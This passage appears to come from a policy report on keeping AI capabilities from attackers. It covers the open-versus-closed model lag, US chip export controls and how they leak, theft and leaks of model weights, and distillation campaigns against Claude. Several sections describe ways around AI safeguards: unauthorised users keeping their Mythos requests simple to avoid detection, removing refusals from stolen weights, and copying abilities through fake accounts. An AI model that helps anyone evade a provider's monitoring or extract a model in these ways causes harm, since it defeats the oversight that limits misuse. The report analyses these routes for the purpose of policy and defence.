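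All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, but developers often have the model well before that. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. If an open model matches Fable 5 four months after that release, the capability will have existed for nearly eight months before attackers could download it. The extra months help defenders only if the developer lets some of them use the model early. A hospital without early access has to wait for the public release, so its head start is only the lag measured from that date.

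### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues think the lag is shrinking. They divide language models into three eras and measure how long open developers took to match the first closed model of each. This took 8.5 months in the era of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 4.8 months in the current era of AI agents. They find that the time has roughly halved with each era. In their account, a frontier company jumps ahead at the start of an era, and the others then work out what it did and copy it, partly through distillation. But three eras are a very small sample, and the result depends on which models are compared. For example, GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which was OpenAI's flagship when the current era began.

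The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the opposite trend. The lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since on both public and private benchmarks. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows how much the estimated lag depends on the measure used. In June 2026 he fitted a straight line to the lag on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. He didn't trust the projection, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's count for the best open model was 93 days.

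It seems that the lag has stayed within a range of several months and that nobody has established a trend. All of these methods measure the past lag, by finding how old a closed model today's best open model can match. A defender such as a hospital needs to know how long open developers will take to match today's best closed model, and it will find out only when they do.

### From data centres to desktop computers

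If a gang rents machines to run a large open model, the company that owns the machines may notice what the gang is doing or ask who is paying. Once an equally capable model fits on a consumer graphics card, the gang can run it without such a company, which was the last party able to deny it access.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier models within a year. Open-weight models were then about three months behind the frontier, so the small models took at most about nine months longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research that runs to late October 2026, contains no newer estimate. The 2025 figure may not hold for AI agents that attack a network for hours, because it dates from before models could do this well. Still, as a rough guide, a government that wants to use cloud companies as a checkpoint has about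 a year from a capability's first release, and for several months of that year attackers can already rent what they need.

### A lag that arose mostly without rules

These lags arose while developers could largely publish what they liked. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models covers certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones. Mozilla writes that Washington considered a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Open developers were behind mainly because they had less money and fewer chips, and because copying others' methods takes time. Some also delayed release, as Z.AI did when it gave GLM-5.3 to security partners first.

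Denial could therefore achieve a longer delay than the measured lag. If every capable developer had to hold back its weights for an extra six months, attackers would get each capability about six months later, but it would be difficult to make every developer do so. Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026 give a rough idea of what a ban in one country would do. The best open model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. An American ban on open release would not have changed the best model an attacker could download that day. A Chinese ban might have nearly doubled the lag, if no developer elsewhere had a better open model than Ergo.

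The lag between the leading models and freely available ones could shrink at any time. By Epoch AI's measure, it fell to zero in 2024 because one company, Meta, published a very good model. Any frontier developer could do the same, and a theft or a jailbreak would also give attackers unrestricted access sooner.

If the recent pattern continues, secrecy and cost will usually keep a new capability out of open models for two months, but seldom for a year. That is enough time for a hospital to search its software for vulnerabilities with the newest model and install available patches. It is far too little time to replace old equipment, which might take years.

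A steady lag affects outmatching differently. Each capability reaches attackers after some months, but by then the closed developers have better models, so a defender who always uses the newest one keeps a lead of several months indefinitely. In October 2026 this lead amounted to 11 points on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The lead probably helps a bank with an active AI defence much more than a water utility with unpatched systems, which an attacker can already break into with last spring's model.

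## What export controls on AI chips have denied China

The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek publish some of the strongest open-weight models. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips away from these companies. Four years later, China has far less computing power than the United States, but its best models are only months behind.

### Why governments control chips

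AI chips are easier to restrict than training methods, which spread through papers and conversation, or model weights, which a thief can carry out of a building on a few hard drives. Chips are physical objects that have to be made, shipped and installed, and very few companies can make good ones. Nvidia, an American company, sells the most. Virtually all high-end AI chips depend on one packaging technology from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to Epoch AI. A government with influence over those two companies can restrict most of the world's supply.

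Chips are also fairly easy to count, at least when they leave the factory. Epoch AI, for example, estimates Nvidia's shipments from its revenue. And a frontier developer needs many chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites experts who think the figure could reach millions by 2030.

### From a ban to licences and back again

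The Commerce Department's rules of October 2022 covered all chips above certain performance limits. The department tightened the rules a year later, and Nvidia developed a weaker chip for China, the H20, that complied with them. In April 2025 the department required licences for the H20. It relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

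American policy kept changing direction. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In December it allowed sales to China of the H200, a much better chip than the H20. According to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Commerce Department formally changed its policy on 13 January 2026 from presuming it would refuse licences for such chips to deciding case by case.

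Throughout this time, Chinese companies could rent the chips they could not buy. This was generally legal if the chips stayed outside China and their owner was not Chinese. In August 2026, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, a US agency started to map these rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls them a loophole in the controls.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this loophole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by an American law firm, sets out its main provisions:

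- **Remote access.** Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will serve a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.
- **Five added countries.** Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The department thinks that chips sent there are especially likely to end up elsewhere.
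- **Foreign factories.** Chinese chip designers will find it harder to have advanced chips made abroad.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, scores roughly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

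The first effects appeared within days, as data centres in Asia looked for American customers and rental prices for Nvidia's newer B300 chip fell, according to Stan (2026) in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. At least one gap remains, because a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*.

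### Chips, compute and capability

People who argue about whether the controls have worked often have different outcomes in mind. The controls might deny China a particular chip, reduce the total compute Chinese companies can use, or keep Chinese models from reaching some capability.

The controls denied China a good deal of compute while barely reducing the number of chips it got. By early 2025, American companies had legally shipped over a million chips designed to fit within the limits, such as the H20, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. But the H20s that China imported before the 2025 ban, at a cost of almost $18 billion, had only as much processing power as about 220,000 H100s.

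Smuggling has the opposite effect, because smugglers concentrate on the best chips. Epoch AI estimated the scale of smuggling in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 *H100-equivalents* (the number of H100s with the same processing power) by the end of 2025, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell.

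The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, about a third of all the compute China had, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's median guess was a quarter, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip shipments, has a higher figure. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. This can be roughly converted using a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, which involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents that would have needed over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is at most about two million H100-equivalents. That could be above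 the top of Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure presumably includes most of 2026.

Nanos and colleagues support the estimate with trade statistics. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. The gap shows that servers pass through other countries, which is not in itself illegal. The implied average price of shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia is better evidence, because at $350,000 to $450,000 per unit it points to AI servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. They keep much of their other data for paying subscribers, so outsiders can't fully check the 1.5-gigawatt estimate.

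### Megaspeed

Rental and smuggling can be hard to tell apart, as with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* traces to a Chinese gaming business. Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

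In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. However, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia claimed to have visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

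Whether those 50,000 chips were diverted affects the national estimate, because the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases together make up about 90% of the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's database, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

The case also shows that a country with strict rules can be slow to enforce them against a customer worth billions of dollars to its largest company. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer got in touch. The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, only after the matter had become a public scandal.

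### How much compute China has

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Licensed sales have contributed far less. Only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November 2026, and shipments had stopped by the end of that month. If Nvidia had sold as many as the US government allowed, China's processing power would have grown by over 250% relative to its projected level for 2026, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*.

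Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. In June 2026 testimony, Feith cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 1% to 2% as much computing capacity that year as the United States. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output and still projected that it would fall from 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

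Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much total compute as China. The Institute for Progress estimated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers only one year's additions and Wang's covers everything installed. But permitted sales, rentals and smuggling have evidently given China a large part of the compute that perfect controls would have denied it.

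For two policies, Rhodium Group projected the ratio between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, inside or outside China.

In the *transactional* scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027, then falls by 2030 to 5 if Chinese chip production grows slowly or 3 if it grows quickly.

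In the *strict* scenario, the government enforces its limits on rentals, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it rises to 17 if Chinese production grows slowly, or falls to 5 if production grows quickly.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute could rise from 6 to 12 without China losing any compute, because the ratio doubles if American compute doubles while China's stays the same. No American rule can recover chips that are already in China. Rhodium Group doesn't expect either scenario in pure form. It thinks the government will most likely fail to commit to either policy because of fear of Chinese retaliation and disagreements within the White House.

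### Why Chinese models stayed close

The controls have done the least to limit China's AI capability. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated the United States and its allies dominant in chips and cloud infrastructure but level with China in AI models. Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months, but even that is small given that the United States has seven times China's compute.

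Much of the explanation lies in *k*, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Suppose that a Chinese developer has 1/*g* of the leader's compute and that both countries' compute grows by a factor of *h* each year. The Chinese developer can then match the leader's present model after

t = ln(g) / ln(h × k) years.

The logarithm turns a large ratio in compute into a modest lag in time. The table applies the formula to Rhodium Group's ratios, assuming compute doubles every year. *k* is either 10, Epoch AI's best guess, or a more conservative 3.

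| US–China compute ratio | Scenario | Lag if *k* = 10 | Lag if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Transactional, fast Chinese production, 2030 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | Transactional with slow production, or strict with fast production, 2030 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 7 | Transactional, 2027 | 8 months | 13 months |
| 12 | Strict, 2027 | 10 months | 17 months |
| 17 | Strict, slow Chinese production, 2030 | 11 months | 19 months |

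Doubling the ratio adds about three months to the lag if *k* is 10 and about five if *k* is 3. The eight-month lag for a ratio of 7 matches Wang's estimate, but *k* is too uncertain for this to be strong confirmation. The formula also assumes that the ratio stays constant and that all of a country's compute goes into one training run. A government or company with less compute overall can still concentrate it on a single model.

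Chinese developers had other ways to stay close. They could spend more on older chips. IFP estimates that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally capable one built with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and a determined state can afford the difference. They could also distil American models. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of this, although Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, notes that analysts also see other explanations for the companies' progress, including more efficient methods. Some developers may also have had access to the banned chips. Chinese financing documents, which Moonshot disputes, indicate that the company rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller.

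It is therefore hard to say how much of the lag the controls caused, because nobody can observe how China would have done if it had been free to buy any chip since 2022, or if the controls had not leaked. American companies also have more revenue and attract many of the best engineers, including Chinese ones, so they might well have led without the controls.

Prices give some indirect evidence that the controls matter, because Chinese buyers would not pay a premium for smuggled chips if they could easily get enough compute another way. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s.

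The next year may not settle the question either. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. But a crackdown on distillation has coincided with the new chip rule, so if the lag grows, it will be hard to tell which one caused it.

### Whether strict controls buy a decisive lead

Supporters of strict controls think the controls can give the United States a decisive lead. They are right only if more compute produces better AI, the government can stop most leaks, and China cannot replace the missing chips in time. There is good evidence that more compute produces better AI, though the formula above suggests that the effect is smaller than the ratios imply. The government has not shown that it can stop most leaks, since it had barely tried to limit rentals before November 2026.

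The supporters' argument also requires a lead of some months to be very valuable, which is the point their opponents dispute most. The value of such a lead depends on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. In its full form, models would build their successors without human help, which Rhodium Group considers not yet possible but perhaps close. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think that the country that gets there first could pull far ahead, so even a few months' lead at the right moment would matter enormously. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, regards recursive self-improvement as one more step in ordinary progress. Both companies have money at stake, as Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

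If Huang is right, a lead of some months matters about as much in AI as in any other industry. It may still help a military or a hospital's defenders, but it is not decisive.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Opponents reply that controls push China to make its own chips, and that the United States then loses its lead and its influence. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that three years of restrictions gained time but also promoted a Chinese industry independent of the West. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese industry analyst who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the switch to domestic chips.

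Strict export controls may speed up China's pursuit of self-reliance in chips, but they can't be the only cause. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it. A government that turns down foreign chips when it can buy them seems likely to pursue self-reliance anyway.

SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of *dies* a year for Huawei if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. A die is the piece of silicon at the heart of a chip. A finished AI chip also needs fast memory and advanced packaging, so a count of dies overstates what China can use. Even one of Tao's experts names the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as a remaining bottleneck. Blablová and Rahman observe in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the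 West on compute* that China's leading AI developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

The opponents' best argument, made by Patel and colleagues, is that when a Chinese company rents chips abroad, American companies earn the profit, and the US government can watch what the company does and cut off its access almost at once. A chip in a Chinese data centre offers none of these advantages. But cutting off access does not take away models the company has already trained. If Washington had ended Moonshot's rentals the day after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, anyone could still have downloaded the model.

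On Rhodium Group's figures, strict controls would give the United States a larger compute advantage over China in 2030 than a transactional policy would, provided that American policy does not affect the growth of Chinese chip production. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would be 17 instead of 5 if Chinese production grows slowly, and 5 instead of 3 if it grows quickly. But if opponents of strict controls are entirely right, strict controls cause fast growth and a transactional policy would keep it slow, so the ratio would be 5 under both policies. The transactional policy might then be preferable, because part of China's compute would be in data centres that American companies could switch off.

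Even then, strict controls give the United States a ratio of 12 in 2027 instead of 7, which by the formula adds two to four months to its lead. The choice depends largely on when a lead will matter most. Someone who expects full recursive self-improvement by 2028 has good reason to accept faster Chinese self-reliance later, but someone who expects a contest lasting decades does not.

### A large state and a small gang

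Chip controls against a large state have raised its costs and probably delayed it somewhat, but they have not kept any known capability out of its reach for long. The controls also still work fairly well when some chips are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, which is a large share of China's compute but only about 3% of the world's, so the American advantage stayed mostly intact.

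The case is weak evidence on whether AI can be denied to small groups, because they do not need to train a frontier model. The November rule applies to companies from embargoed countries that use the equivalent of more than about 750 H100s, while a gang could run a disinformation or phishing campaign on ten older chips. Small purchases are also harder to detect. C4ADS (2026), an organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips within about half a year, hidden inside larger contracts with obscure suppliers.

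Chip controls might still affect the gang indirectly, since the best models it can download are Chinese. If the controls slow Moonshot and Z.AI, the gang waits longer for its next model, but only until a developer outside China publishes one as good. In early December 2026 the best American open model trailed the best Chinese one by less than three months, so the extra wait would have been short.

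## Securing model weights, and why a leak cannot be undone

The gang has to wait for open models because it cannot make a frontier model itself. A thief who copies a developer's weights gets the product of the developer's compute, data and research without waiting or paying for training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra.

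### What a thief gains

According to RAND, a thief needs only computing power and the model's *architecture* (the plan of how the weights fit together) to use stolen weights without restrictions, and might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief can then run the model in private, train it not to refuse requests, and give copies to anyone at almost no cost.

A company that keeps its model weights private and sells access can watch for misuse, patch its safeguards or switch the model off. Even the chance of being noticed may restrain people. In 2026 outsiders got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had reserved for selected users. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that they asked it only for simple things such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them and shut them out.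 If they had been running a copy of the weights on their own machines, they would not have had that reason to hold back.

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers to comply with a US government order to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). It could not have disabled a stolen copy. But disabling the models also took them away from defenders, and more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift its order for that reason.

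AISI writes that when a developer publishes weights, it "permanently" loses its options for controlling the model. Anyone can then remove the safeguards, share copies and run the model on private systems that nobody monitors. AISI also counts this permanence as a benefit of open models, because users can build on a model that its developer cannot change or withdraw. After a theft, only the thief has the model at first, but the developer has lost control of that copy just as completely.

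Copies can spread quickly. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Digital Applied reports that within hours developers had copied all 512,000 lines across the code-sharing site GitHub. The leak did not include any weights. Those are much larger files and would take longer to spread, but people often download open models of similar size.

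### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND tried to define how well a company would have to protect its weights against different thieves. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and identified 38 distinct ways to get at weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. The experts then estimated how feasible each of these was for five classes of attacker. RAND defined a security level (SL) to match each class:

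| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations |

SL3 should therefore be enough against the gang, while SL5 is needed against a great power that badly wants a particular model. The boundaries are rough because the feasibility scores are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

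RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach for AI companies at the time. SL5 security must stop attackers with state resources and expertise years ahead of anything public, who may know of weaknesses that the defender doesn't. Customers also use an AI company's model around the clock, which limits how far the company can isolate the weights from the internet. RAND concluded that sufficient security would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make, and that companies would have to start at once.

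The large size of model weights helps the defender because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. RAND estimated that frontier models took up terabytes and expected them to grow. If a data centre's outgoing connections could carry only 10 gigabytes a day beyond what the defender had accounted for, a two-terabyte model would take 200 days to leave over the network. Most staff also do not need to read the full weights. They can use the model through an interface that does not let them copy it.

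Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a valuable training method can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A leaked method can lower the cost of making a model, though it does not give an attacker a finished one. Like leaked weights, it cannot be taken back.

### Where the laboratories stand

AI companies don't publish their security levels, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The speaker said some researchers still kept model weights on their own laptops, though companies were likely to increasingly confine the weights to data centres.

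*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is the first version of a detailed standard for the top level, covering data centres that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states. Building such a data centre is much harder than publishing a standard, and no leading company is publicly known to have done so. Hendrycks and colleagues, as noted above, doubted in 2025 that security against a superpower was realistic.

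Outsiders therefore have to judge mostly from incidents. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for it, and the weights appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the model. Meta never regained control of them, and a few months later it published LLaMA's successor openly. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked. Both leaks apparently came from people with legitimate access, so better protection against hackers would not have prevented them.

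As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights from a company that keeps them private. Two incidents in the autumn of 2026 came closer to the leading companies' secrets, but no one reported stolen weights in either.

The first involved Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. It used AI agents to test Anthropic's defences under a programme that invites outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. For several days Cathedral tried and failed to break into Anthropic's own software, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). It then turned to business software Anthropic had bought from other companies, and its agents broke in within 12 hours. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

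Anthropic said that the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that it had detected some of the activity itself and cut off access the same day. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Cathedral still disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing. Neither company is neutral, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post*, thought that the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

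The test suggests that Anthropic protects its weights much better than its payroll. It is weak evidence of how well Anthropic would withstand an attack by a state, which would have more than a few days and would not stop once it had enough for a report. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data, so nobody knows how much further its agents could have got.

In the second incident, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room on 30 September 2026. On 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of planting it. OpenAI had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). If the charge is true, the engineer was trying to record conversations, which may well have included the kind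 of knowledge that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about.

All this fits a rough guess that the leading companies' weights are safe from most criminals but not from a determined great power. The lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence that gangs have failed than that states have. If a gang had stolen a frontier model and sold copies, somebody would probably have noticed. A spy agency would keep quiet, so the public record would look much the same whether or not it had succeeded.

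### Whether one leak ends denial

A single leak arguably ends denial, because defenders have to stop every copy, anyone with one copy can easily make more, and nobody can prove that the last one is gone. If the weights are on thousands of computers in dozens of countries, no court order or police raid will get them all back.

There are good objections to this argument, though they do not all work against every kind of danger.

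**Running the model takes chips and skill.** A thief cannot openly ask a hosting company to serve a stolen model, so someone has to set it up on suitable machines. This would stop many amateurs. The need for chips also limits states, because a country with a seventh of its rival's compute can run only about a seventh as many copies of the same model. Chip controls therefore still help somewhat after a theft if the thief wants many copies to work as hackers or researchers, but they help much less if one copy is enough to do the damage.

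The cost of running a model is also falling. RAND estimated that running a model in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At that rate, the 100 million tokens in one of AISI's long simulated attacks would have cost up to $500. In 2026 AISI estimated the cost with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19. These figures come from companies that spread the cost of their machines over many customers, so a thief working alone would pay more. Still, running costs are falling so fast that they can only delay the thief.

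**A stolen model becomes outdated** as its developer builds better ones. AISI has found that open models match the frontier in hacking ability after four to seven months, so a gang that stole a newly released model would be ahead of other gangs for about that long. If it stole the model before release, it would also gain the time between the end of training and release, perhaps four more months for Fable 5.

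The theft of a model's weights may be less disastrous than it first seems, but only because other developers soon release similar models openly. If governments stopped open releases, a single stolen copy could put a gang years ahead. A leak can therefore do more harm when attackers have fewer other ways to get a capable model.

**A state may not share what it steals.** Publishing the weights would reveal the theft and give the model to the thief's own enemies, so a theft by a great power might leave the gang no better off. But the thief has to guard its copy too, and by the leak formula given earlier, each additional holder raises the chance of another leak. The original developer cannot inspect the thief's security or help improve it. The US National Security Agency failed to protect some of its own secret hacking tools, which somebody published in 2017. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware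 used one of them in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

The objection that stolen models become outdated fails when the harm requires only a fixed level of capability. Suppose a stolen model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. It will still be able to do so in ten years, however good the developer's newest model is by then, and its users may have improved it with better tools. Only better defences, such as vaccines or screening of DNA orders, can make the old model less dangerous. The objection that running a stolen model takes chips and skill gets weaker every year, and the objection that a secretive state would keep the weights to itself holds only until that state makes a mistake.

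If the goal is to keep defenders ahead of attackers, the ageing of stolen models is a strong objection to the claim that a leak cannot be undone. A bank whose defensive AI is a year ahead of the stolen model may be fairly safe from it, and a country that loses one model can regain its lead with the next if it stops the thief from taking that one too. A leak therefore usually sets this goal back by some months. But if the goal is to keep a fixed level of capability away from attackers, a public leak ends denial for everyone who can afford to run the model, and that group keeps growing.

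### Distillation as a partial leak

An attacker can also copy part of a model's ability by distillation, which requires only the model's answers, not its weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that secretly distill a competitor's model, usually through networks of false accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so volume alone may not reveal a fraudulent account. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale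 Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

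The advisory offers little evidence that outsiders can check, and at least one detail cannot be right. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The error doesn't disprove the campaigns, and Anthropic independently reports similar ones, but it suggests some caution about the claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

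How much ability distillation transfers seems to vary. Kimi K3 scored less than half as well as the top American models in the British and American hacking test, despite the data from Fable 5. Z.AI may have gained more from distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that Z.AI (under its older name, Zhipu) distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, it did so while developing GLM-5.3. That model nearly matched the American models of April. Z.AI then published the weights, so some of the abilities that closed companies had kept behind safeguards are probably now in a model that nobody can withdraw.

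Distillation is easier to limit than theft because the copier needs continued access to the original. The three agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share their findings with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Altered answers could hurt honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation. Anthropic has concentrated on hiding Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. It has also closed tens of thousands of accounts. Yang reports that its new system has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

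Anthropic said in October 2026 that, on early evidence, these measures had cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. For a campaign as large as Alibaba's, a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million exchanges, but a 90% cut would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three companies in the February report collected in total.

Copiers can also get round these defences. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, writes that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. The developer then sees only ordinary customers. Better defences do nothing about data that copiers already have. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, probably too soon for the new defences to have affected it much.

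## What the record of nuclear nonproliferation shows

Nuclear weapons are the technology that governments have tried longest and hardest to keep others from getting. Hendrycks and colleagues base much of their plan for AI on that effort, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people feared in the 1960s, but that success depended on conditions that hold fairly well for the largest AI training runs and hardly at all for small models.

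### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

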